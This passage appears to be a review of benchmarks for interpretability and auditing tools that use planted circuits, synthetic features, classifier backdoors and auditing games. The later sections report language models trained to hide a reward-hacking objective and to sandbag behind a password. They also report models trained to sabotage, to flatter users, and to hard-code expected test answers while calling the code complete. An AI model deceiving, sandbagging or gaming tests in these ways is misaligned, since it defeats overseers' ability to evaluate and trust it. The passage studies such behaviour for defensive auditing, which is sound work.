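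Each of these circuit tests uses a single strength of planted circuit, and none plots recovery against strength. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until the planted circuit accounted for every swap, so tools are tested on a circuit that is fully present. Testing a range of strengths would require models in which the circuit accounts for only part of the behaviour, which researchers could produce, for instance, by stopping training early.

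### Making activations with known directions

Synthetic activations allow finer control, and researchers mainly use them to test sparse autoencoders. In these studies, a "feature" is one of the true directions the researchers chose, and a "latent" is an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. The aim is for each latent to match a feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate each activation **a** as a sum

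**a** = *c*₁**d**₁ + *c*₂**d**₂ + … + *c*_N **d**_N + **b**

where each **d** is a feature's direction, with length 1, and **b** is a constant offset. Most of the coefficients *c* are zero in any one activation. Feature *i* fires with probability *p*_i, and when it does, its coefficient is drawn from a bell curve with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, with negative values set to zero. The autoencoder trains on the activations alone and never sees the directions.

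Researchers can set three kinds of dose here, all properties of the internal signal: how often a feature fires (*p*), how strongly it fires (μ and σ), and how crowded the space is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding by taking each feature's largest overlap with any other feature and averaging over all features. The overlap is the absolute cosine similarity of the two features' directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

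The autoencoder is graded with two scores, which later work calls GT-MCC and GT-F1 (GT stands for ground truth). GT-MCC is the average overlap between the directions of latents and features, after pairing them one to one so that the total overlap is as high as possible. GT-F1 measures how well each latent's firing detects its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is on, and recall is the share of the times the feature is on that the latent fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and GT-F1 is the average F1 over the latents.

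In a simple two-dimensional example, the features are **d**₁ = (1, 0) and **d**₂ = (0, 1), and an autoencoder has latents **w**₁ = (1, 0) and **w**₂ = (0.69, 0.72). The best pairing matches **w**₁ with **d**₁, with an overlap of 1, and **w**₂ with **d**₂, with an overlap of 0.72. GT-MCC is the average overlap, 0.86.

Now suppose that **d**₂ is on in 4 of 10 activations. The second latent fires in 3 of those, and because it leans towards **d**₁, it also fires in 3 activations where only **d**₁ is on. Its precision is 3/6, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 0.6. If the first latent fires exactly when **d**₁ is on, its F1 is 1, and GT-F1 is 0.8.

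Neither score measures the percentage of features found. If a feature counts as recovered when some latent overlaps it by more than 0.8, the same autoencoder has recovered one of the two features. Random directions also score above zero on GT-MCC, because they overlap a little by chance.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average overlap of about 0.15 between each feature and its nearest neighbour. A dictionary of random directions should therefore have a GT-MCC of roughly 0.15. The most common features fire in up to 40 per cent of activations and the rarest in 0.05 per cent. Many features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as a breed of dog, can fire only if a more general one does. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so it cannot have a separate latent for every feature.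 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they think autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to represent.

No autoencoder design tested came close to a perfect score. The best, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached a peak GT-F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was present in the activations but the autoencoders failed to separate it out.

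Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler test and got worse results. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and set the correct number to activate. When every feature fired equally often, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good reconstruction, but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK design, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

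TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9 per cent. It keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit allows fewer solutions that reconstruct well with the wrong directions. A wrong dictionary can still reconstruct data well because many dictionaries can approximate the same data, a problem known from older mathematical work on sparse decomposition.

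The two groups ranked the Matryoshka design differently on the same benchmark, SynthSAEBench. Of the four autoencoders Korznikov and colleagues ran, TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.644 between each true feature and its nearest latent when 20 latents were active. Matryoshka did worst, with 0.309. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka did best, though they did not test TopK. Korznikov and colleagues average over true features, including any the autoencoder has no latent for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used GT-MCC, which averages over matched pairs, and they modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire. Even with exact ground truth, a ranking of tools can depend on the score and the training details.

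### Recovery against frequency, strength and crowding

In these studies, recovery depends most clearly on how often a feature fires. In the second version of their test, Korznikov and colleagues spread the firing rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.0003 to 6 per cent of activations. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but they recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. TopK recovered 43 per cent of all features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The training objective favours this outcome because missing a common feature increases reconstruction error more than missing a rare one.

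These percentages imply rough thresholds. If a design recovered every feature above a certain firing rate and none below it, recovering 8 per cent of features would put that threshold at about 3 per cent, and recovering 43 per cent would put it at about 0.09 per cent, roughly 30 times lower. These thresholds fit the results from the first version of the test, where every feature fired in 0.625 per cent of activations. That rate is above TopK's threshold and below the others', and TopK recovered nearly everything while the others recovered almost nothing. The real cut-offs are less sharp than this calculation assumes, and features that all fire equally often may compete differently for latents.

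The curve for one design, Matryoshka, does not rise throughout. It recovered somewhat more of the features with intermediate firing rates but missed some of the most frequent ones. This is a small counterexample to the idea that a tool must find a stronger signal more often, and it comes from a setting with exact ground truth.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the firing rates of all features by the same factor and reduced the number of active latents in proportion. The ranking of designs stayed broadly the same. They plot the recovery curves without quoting values. Because two settings changed at once, the curves do not isolate the effect of firing rate.

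None of these studies reports how recovery varies with a feature's average firing strength, although the software allows it. In SynthSAEBench, average strength falls from 5.0 for the most common features to 4.0 for the rarest, so strength and frequency are also correlated. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of firing strengths from 0.5 to 10, GT-MCC improved and GT-F1 fell for every design. They explain that occasional very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings become hard to tell from the noise of overlapping features.

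Some of the fall in GT-F1 follows from the definitions. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about 31 per cent of draws are negative and become zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's definition of the score still counts these as firings, although no tool could detect them. The same change raises the average strength of a firing from 5 to about 7, so the improvement in GT-MCC may partly reflect strength as well as spread.

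They varied crowding by representing the same 16,384 features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. Most designs explained less of the variance as the space became more crowded. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, explained more. But its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell, so it was using chance overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations without learning the features. An evaluator who measured only reconstruction would have concluded that the tool improved as the task became harder. Stronger correlations between features had a milder effect, with GT-F1 falling slightly and GT-MCC showing no clear trend.

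| Dose | What the researchers varied | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Rates across features within one dataset | Mostly the commonest features recovered; Matryoshka missed some of these |
| Firing rate | All rates together, with fewer active latents | Similar ranking of designs; curves only as plots |
| Average strength | Nothing | Not reported |
| Spread of strengths | Standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 | GT-MCC rose, GT-F1 fell |
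| Crowding | 256 to 1,536 dimensions | Both scores fell with crowding for matching pursuit; other curves only as plots |

These curves also differ from the detection curve for a planted behaviour because they show how well one tool recovers many features, each at its own dose. The features compete for a limited number of latents, so a feature that fires in 1 per cent of activations may be harder to recover when the others are more common. The results suggest that an audit using a sparse autoencoder might miss a planted behaviour if it depends on a feature that rarely fires in the autoencoder's training data.

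### Whether common scores track recovery

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check three of these scores. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most tied to one concept and measures whether classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender. It then switches off the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears.

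Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs and compared their ranking on each score with their ranking on GT-MCC, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are reversed. Each score depends on how many latents the evaluator uses or switches off.

| Score | Number of latents | Rank correlation with GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
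| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked GT-MCC reasonably well, but it saturated. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP had no relation to GT-MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR looked acceptable at 10 latents, but at 500 it tended to rank autoencoders with lower GT-MCC higher. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions and activations, a positive control that is possible only when researchers know both exactly. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

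The results also depended on how often features fired. When Chanin made every feature fire 1.5 times as often, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC among trained autoencoders dropped from 0.65 to −0.10, although a rank correlation over only five trained autoencoders can vary widely by chance. As a negative control, Chanin also tested sparse probing on rare features that the autoencoders were too small to learn. Its score there should have been unrelated to autoencoder quality, but the correlation rose from 0.13 at half the standard firing rate to 0.23 at the standard rate and 0.73 at 1.5 times that rate. Frequent features apparently leaked into latents for other features, so a negative control that works at one firing rate may fail at another.

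Chanin could not test automated interpretability this way, because the procedure needs natural language. One language model writes a label for a latent, and another uses the label to predict when the latent fires. The score measures whether the label predicts this correctly, not whether the latent's direction corresponds to anything in the model being studied. In a check on a real autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2b, shuffling the directions so that each latent had the wrong one left the score unchanged at 0.790.

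Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In their strongest baseline, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, this leaves practically no chance that any latent can reach an arbitrary true feature. Even so, baselines with random components scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. On causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

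Korznikov and colleagues describe these results with the word "match", which is slightly too strong. Across models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training improves the scores, but most of each score can be achieved without learning any true features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations, and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

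### What exact ground truth costs in realism

InterpBench models are tiny, and each performs a single algorithm, whereas a language model handles many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their models are still a reasonable stand-in. First, the weights they examined have a similar distribution to those of a model trained normally on the same task. Second, they ran ACDC on compiled, InterpBench and normally trained models, disabled the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across 11 randomly chosen tasks, InterpBench models followed the accuracy of normally trained models more closely than compiled models did. This supports using InterpBench models over Tracr's compiled ones, but the normally trained models were small and performed the same simple tasks.

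Khan and colleagues tested their agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. This is encouraging, but it is only one circuit, and the reference answers came from earlier researchers' analysis rather than a known construction. Khan and colleagues warn that agents may recall published circuits, so they left the well-known GPT-2 circuit out of their benchmark.

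Synthetic activations assume that features are straight directions that add together, which may not hold for every concept in a real model. Nobody knows the right number of features, how much they should overlap or how they should correlate. In defence of their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list findings from language models that it reproduces. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct poorly but do well on other measures, and matching pursuit does the reverse. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders perform almost equally. Supervised classifiers beat autoencoders at detecting concepts, and activating more latents raises recall but lowers precision. In Chanin's study, TPP and SCR, the scores that failed on synthetic data, also behaved badly on Gemma-2-2b. When 500 latents were switched off, autoencoders that had trained for longer scored lower.

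These matches concern rankings and general patterns, so they do not show that a threshold measured on synthetic data, such as a firing rate of 3 per cent, would apply to a language model. At least one ranking did not hold on a language model. TopK's near-perfect recovery in the simple test suggested that it was a much better design than the others, but on Gemma-2-2b its partly random versions were still competitive with its trained version, as was true of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the synthetic setup.

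Researchers in both lines of work argue that failure on constructed data is more informative than success, because a tool that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the constructed task is easier in every respect that matters to the tool. InterpBench's unusually small gradients may hurt tools that would do better on ordinary networks. The simple test by Korznikov and colleagues is easier in that it leaves out correlations between features, but harder in that it fits 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Random directions at that density have an average nearest-neighbour overlap of about 0.36, more than twice the 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would produce an overlap of about 0.15.

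## Backdoors and planted cues in classifiers

An older and larger set of tests uses classifiers, models that sort inputs such as images or text into classes. The planted behaviour is usually a backdoor. For example, a model may label traffic signs correctly except when a small red polygon appears on one kind of sign, which it then mistakes for another kind.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme funded several teams to build detectors that estimate the probability that a finished model contains a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

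### How TrojAI built and scored its tests

The evaluators, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner institutions, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For the early image rounds, they pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, then added a coloured polygon to some images and changed their labels. They also put the polygon on other kinds of sign without changing the label, so the model had to learn the intended switch between two classes and could not just react to the polygon. In later rounds, triggers included words, phrases and colour filters over a whole image, and the models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with nine billion weights.

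The evaluators generally kept only models that were accurate on ordinary inputs and had reliable backdoors. In one language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. This filtering made the labels trustworthy but left few weak backdoors in the official test sets.

Each round had a public training set of labelled models and a hidden test set. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. Most rounds also had a second hidden set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

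At first, NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69, and the early target was half that. Teams therefore moved their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. NIST later switched to AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

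### Searching for a trigger or classifying the weights

Most of the detectors belong to two families. One of them, trigger search, which the programme calls trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger by adding a pattern to sample images and adjusting it until the model assigns them all to some target class. If a small pattern does this unusually well, the model is suspect. The method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it needs a lot of computation.

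Triggers are harder to search for in text because words cannot change by tiny steps. BAIT, a backdoor detector for language models, reconstructs the response that a trigger produces. In its developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods.

Weight classifiers look for backdoors in a model's weights, without needing any inputs. They reduce the weights to summary numbers, such as the largest value in each layer, and learn from labelled models which numbers go with a backdoor. Because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, some detectors sort the weights first. Weight classifiers are fast and work best on small models, when many similar labelled models are available. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. If all the models in a round come from the same starting model,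 subtracting its weights from theirs makes detection much easier.

A few detectors use a model's outputs instead. One successful method trains "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then tests for differences between them.

### Detection results and false alarms

Reese and colleagues list trigger-search results for 17 rounds. The best team's AUROC was at least 0.86 in 16 of them and 0.71 in the other, which concerned network traffic. Results could vary widely within a round. In the December 2020 image round, one team's trigger search scored 0.92 and another's 0.65.

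In the April 2024 round, one of the two main rounds on language models, four teams ranked the 12 test models perfectly. In the other, in October 2024, no detector reached 0.6. How the evaluators planted the April backdoors may explain part of the difference. Those models were trained on fixed trigger phrases so often that they would complete them unprompted. Given the word "mercury", for example, one would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The evaluators then developed backdoors that changed the meaning of a response, for instance by making the model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

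Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. The evaluators tested detectors built for each of three image rounds on the models from all three. One team's detectors for the February 2021 round did well on that round's models but did not generalise to the two earlier rounds, although another team's detectors became more general over time.

False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model may consistently confuse two classes, and a carefully optimised pattern (an adversarial example) can fool almost any classifier. A trigger search can therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted.

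The evaluators took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. Across the first 12 rounds, they counted 126 out of 1,730 clean models, or 7 per cent. The share ranged from 1 to 14 per cent by round. The largest count, 36 of 252, came from a round in which some models labelled clean were actually poisoned, so the detectors may have been right about some of them. Without that round, the share is 6 per cent.

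An individual detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher. In a 2021 round on text sentiment classification, eight of the better detectors flagged 85 per cent of backdoored models and 8 per cent of clean ones. The results for five detectors in a 2024 round on Windows malware imply that they flagged 83 per cent of backdoored models and 72 per cent of clean ones. Their average AUROC was 0.72, but at the threshold the evaluators used, an alarm gave almost no information about whether a model was backdoored.

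### Detection of stronger and weaker backdoors

One TrojAI team, at Indiana University, gave a theoretical reason to expect stronger backdoors to be easier to detect. The team measured how far backdoor training shifts the combined distribution of a model's inputs and outputs. If triggered inputs practically never occur by chance, the team's upper and lower bounds on this distance meet at

*d* = β*p* / (1 + β*p*)

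Here *p* is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would work, and β reflects how over-represented triggered inputs become through backdoor training. With β = 1, a trigger that works on a tenth of inputs gives a distance of 0.091, and one that works on a hundredth gives 0.0099. Side effects, where the backdoor also changes the model's outputs on inputs without the exact trigger, increase the distance. The formula predicts how often a detector succeeds only if the detector responds to this distance.

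The most direct evidence comes from models that the evaluators had rejected because their backdoors were too weak. Strength here means the attack success rate, the fraction of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor works. In an August 2023 question-answering round, official models needed a rate of at least 0.75, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators ran every submitted detector on the rejected models, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, so the detectors' performance did not depend much on how well the backdoor worked.

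Results were less reassuring for the language models from April 2024. Four detectors had perfect scores on the official models, but their performance varied widely on 12 rejected models whose triggers all succeeded less than 95 per cent of the time, and the worst did little better than chance. Both experiments compare only two groups of models, and the rejected models may differ from the official ones in more than strength. Another study set the training intensity deliberately and ran TrojAI detectors on the resulting models.

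The evaluators also examined how detector accuracy varied with the properties of the models in each round. The table shows five results that involve some kind of dose.

| Round | Dose and dividing line | Accuracy below the line | Accuracy at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, 2021 | 3,108 poisoned training examples | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 15,000 poisoned training examples | 61.9% | 94.1% |
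| PDF malware, 2022 | Trigger of 14 features | 92.1% | 87.3% |
| Android apps, 2023 | 17.2% attack success | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Mixed text tasks, 2022 | Score of 98.8 on triggered inputs | 72.2% | 90.4% |

Accuracy was lower at the higher dose in three rounds and higher in two. These differences are weak evidence in either direction, because the cutoffs between lower and higher doses were set in the analysis and the evaluators did not hold other properties constant. The verdict counts also make the samples look larger than they are. In the PDF round, 120 detectors judged the same 60 backdoored models, which produced 7,200 verdicts.

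Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on two other rounds. For the February 2021 image round, they say detection was harder when more of the data carried the trigger, but they also list low trigger fractions among the difficult cases. For the August 2022 object detection round, they report 89 per cent accuracy for small triggers and 78 per cent for larger ones, but conclude that larger triggers were easier to identify.

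The kind of trigger often mattered more than its strength. In the September 2022 image round, detection accuracy on backdoored models dropped by more than 20 per cent when no trigger was a filter over the whole image. This is surprising, because many detectors look for small local patterns.

A separate experiment shows that a difference in training can look like an effect of strength. The evaluators trained linear probes on language models' activations to recognise when a backdoor was active. Across all the backdoors, probe performance correlated with attack success at about 0.8. But in one type of backdoor, the planted response immediately followed the trigger in training, while in the other it appeared at a random later point. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.998 on the first type and 0.865 on the second. The correlation with attack success was 0.48 within the first type and −0.20 within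 the second. Probe performance barely correlated with the share of poisoned data. The probes were trained on examples labelled as triggered or untriggered, so the results show what information the activations contain, but an auditor who did not know the trigger could not have built these probes.

### Identifying the trigger

Identifying a backdoor's trigger is a more relevant test of an interpretability tool than detecting that a model has a backdoor, because the tool is supposed to explain what the model has learned. A detector only has to classify the model as backdoored or clean, and it may do so by using some side effect of the planting. Finding the trigger means picking it out from an enormous number of possible inputs, and a weight classifier doesn't help with this. A trigger search does produce a pattern, but the pattern may cause misclassification without resembling the real trigger,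 or may be meaningless to a person.

Earlier tests of this kind evaluated feature-attribution (or saliency) methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. If researchers plant a visual cue, they know which pixels the method should highlight. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions help people identify simple bugs in models, and other researchers compared attributions from clean and faulty models. In these tests, attribution methods often struggled to beat trivial baselines.

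Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on images containing a planted patch and measured how well each method's highlighting matched the patch's location. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the model. The test was easier than searching for an unknown backdoor, because it used images that contained the trigger, which an auditor would not usually have.

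The main part of their study therefore tested tools that generate images from scratch to show what drives a model towards a given class. They planted 12 backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes. A small patch triggered four of them, such as a smiley face that made the model label any image "bullfrog". Another four responded to a visual style, such as jaguar fur applied to the whole picture. The last four responded to an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the model label any photograph containing one "cicada". The researchers poisoned one training image in 3,000 for patches and styles, and about one in 1,500 for objects.

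Each of nine tools produced ten images per backdoor. For each tool, a hundred crowdworkers used the images to try to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No tool helped people choose correctly more than 49 per cent of the time. The most successful tools adjusted an image generator to make patches that fooled the classifier, or searched for natural images with a similar effect. None worked when the trigger was a style. Showing people the images from all nine tools together gave the highest average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

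This test is easier than a real audit. The tools were given the class each backdoor targeted, and the crowdworkers chose from options that included the right answer. As in AuditBench, every question also presupposed that there was something to find.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later public competition on the same network. One entry, which improved on an image-generator method from the earlier study, beat the 49 per cent record. Style triggers were still hard to identify.

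Reese and colleagues report FEUD's results separately for each backdoor. FEUD, the entry with the second-highest average, searches for a patch that triggers the target class, uses an image-to-text model to describe it, and has an image generator redraw it to look more natural.

| Triggers | Works on | Attack success | Correct identification with FEUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley and clownfish patches | Any image | 95.8%, 93.3% | 82%, 92% |
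| Green star and strawberry patches | One class | 98.0%, 92.0% | 45%, 17% |
| Jaguar and elephant-skin styles | Any image | 98.1%, 100% | 13%, 5% |
| Jellybean and wood-grain styles | One class | 96.0%, 82.0% | 27%, 5% |
| Fork, sandwich, doughnut and apple | Any image | 30.8%, 37.2%, 42.8%, 38.7% | 85%, 88%, 76%, 3% |

In these results, a backdoor's success rate does not predict whether people identify its trigger. The elephant-skin backdoor worked every time, but almost nobody identified it, while 88 per cent of people identified the sandwich, which worked 37 per cent of the time. People identified style triggers 12.5 per cent of the time on average, the rate expected from guessing. Much of this is because FEUD was designed mainly for patches. But the apple and the sandwich are the same kind of trigger and have nearly the same success rate, and their identification rates still differ by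 85 percentage points. A dose-response curve that mixed different triggers would mostly show which triggers suited the tool.

The competition also included four secret backdoors triggered by objects, which entrants could identify by any means. Two of the five entries named all four objects. All five found the spoon (24.2 per cent attack success), four found the chair (17.6 per cent), three found the carrot (32.2 per cent) and three found the potted plant (40.0 per cent). Four backdoors are too few to establish a trend, but the strongest, the potted plant, was not the easiest to find. Both of the fully successful entries compared the backdoored network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, used a form of model diffing that ranked concepts by how much more strongly they affected the backdoored network.

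### Whether backdoors resemble real faults

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault. A real fault may also have no single trigger or wrong answer. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues accept that not all real faults resemble backdoors, but argue that such tests offer "a basic sanity check".

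As with synthetic data, this supports using the tests to reject tools more than using them to approve tools. Even failure can be ambiguous, since the poor results for styles may mean that crowdworkers cannot recognise a style from a generated image, even if the tool has recovered it. The 2023 study leaves open how strongly failure counts against a tool.

The object triggers are closer to real faults than some other backdoors. They required no image editing, only wrong labels on photographs that happened to contain a fork or an apple. Ordinary classifiers learn similar shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and suspect that they cause some of the false alarms on clean models. If so, those alarms reveal real weaknesses, but the evaluators could not score them as successes because nobody knew in advance which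 shortcuts the clean models had learned.

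## Auditing games and automated audits of language models

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a problem in a language model and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The task is more open-ended than looking for a backdoor in an image classifier, because almost any pattern in a chatbot's answers could be the planted one. People did the auditing in the first games, but language-model agents now do much of it, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and compare tools.

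### A model with a hidden objective

Many chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers as a substitute for human judgement. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a chatbot to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the chatbot added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. Three of the four teams that investigated the chatbot detected the objective.

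In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the three stages of planting on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit the biases, using pairs of answers in which one exploited more of them than the other. Finally, they trained it to hide its objective when questioned. Marks and colleagues had used example answers and reinforcement learning for the second stage.

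The second stage left out five of the biases to test whether the model had learned a general aim or only a list of habits. The model exploited the omitted biases too, which suggests it had learned a general aim. A version trained only on high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way. The same documents can lead to either result, so researchers who plant an objective have to check what the model learned.

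Marks and colleagues had some success with two black-box tools that make the model write as someone other than the assistant. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In third-person sampling, it continues a text about an assistant with strange habits. Information about reward-model biases appeared in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, respectively. Even at 1.2 per cent, an auditor who read 100 samples would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one clue.

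In the replication, both tools worked until the third stage of training and then almost never revealed anything. The two test models had the same planted objective, but a tool's success on one did not carry over to the other. The difference could come from the underlying model or from the changes to the training.

Sheshadri and colleagues still found a possible lead in the replicated model using a sparse autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's features activated when the model exploited several unrelated biases, and also on the synthetic documents about them. In the original Llama, however, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual label might have meant little to an auditor. The researchers did not run an auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team. The autoencoder in the original game had an advantage because Marks and colleagues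 had trained it on the synthetic documents.

### Games with benign models

The teams in that game investigated only one model, and it had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure a false-alarm rate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added benign models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to decide which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

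The rules defined sandbagging and benign models by their scores. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given a password, which showed that it could do the task. A benign model had to score no more than 5 percentage points below the model it came from. The red team could also give benign models harmless oddities to provoke false alarms. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to every benign one, and a referee had to find its evidence clear enough.

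The main game had two sandbagging models and three benign ones. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly, whereas calling every model benign would have got three right. The team put the probability of sandbagging at 91 to 95 per cent for the three benign models and at 25 per cent for one of the sandbagging models.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Its estimated probability of sandbagging rose to 96 per cent for the sandbagging model it had missed, but fell to 49 per cent for both a benign model and the sandbagging model it had previously caught. It ended with two correct classifications. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

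Auditors did much better in a later game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to hide it. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. The two games used different behaviours, auditors and tools, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of concealment. The comparison does show why a planted behaviour's dose only partly determines how easy it is to find.

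### Replacing the auditors with agents

A person who has learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again. Auditors also differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. If one team wins with a sparse autoencoder and another loses without one, the difference may be due to the tool, the auditors' skill or luck.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues addressed this problem in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Agents can start from the same state any number of times, so researchers can measure a tool's value by comparing average success with and without it. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the hidden-objective game in 13 per cent of runs. It often failed to drop an early hypothesis.

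Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. This gain is modest, because if runs succeeded independently, four of them would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time. Either the agents tended to fail together, or the pooling step failed to select correct answers.

Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that writes a test for a behaviour it has been told about. Its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which fits a rising dose-response curve, but the study did not deliberately vary strength. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and revealed 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person then had to review the transcripts.

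The investigator's success rate on the hidden-objective game may be too high, because the researchers developed it on the same game they used to test it. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may be of little use to a human auditor, and vice versa.

### The AuditBench models

AuditBench extends the approach from a handful of test models to 56. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four versions. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need particular circumstances. The model with Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect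 and presents it as a complete solution.

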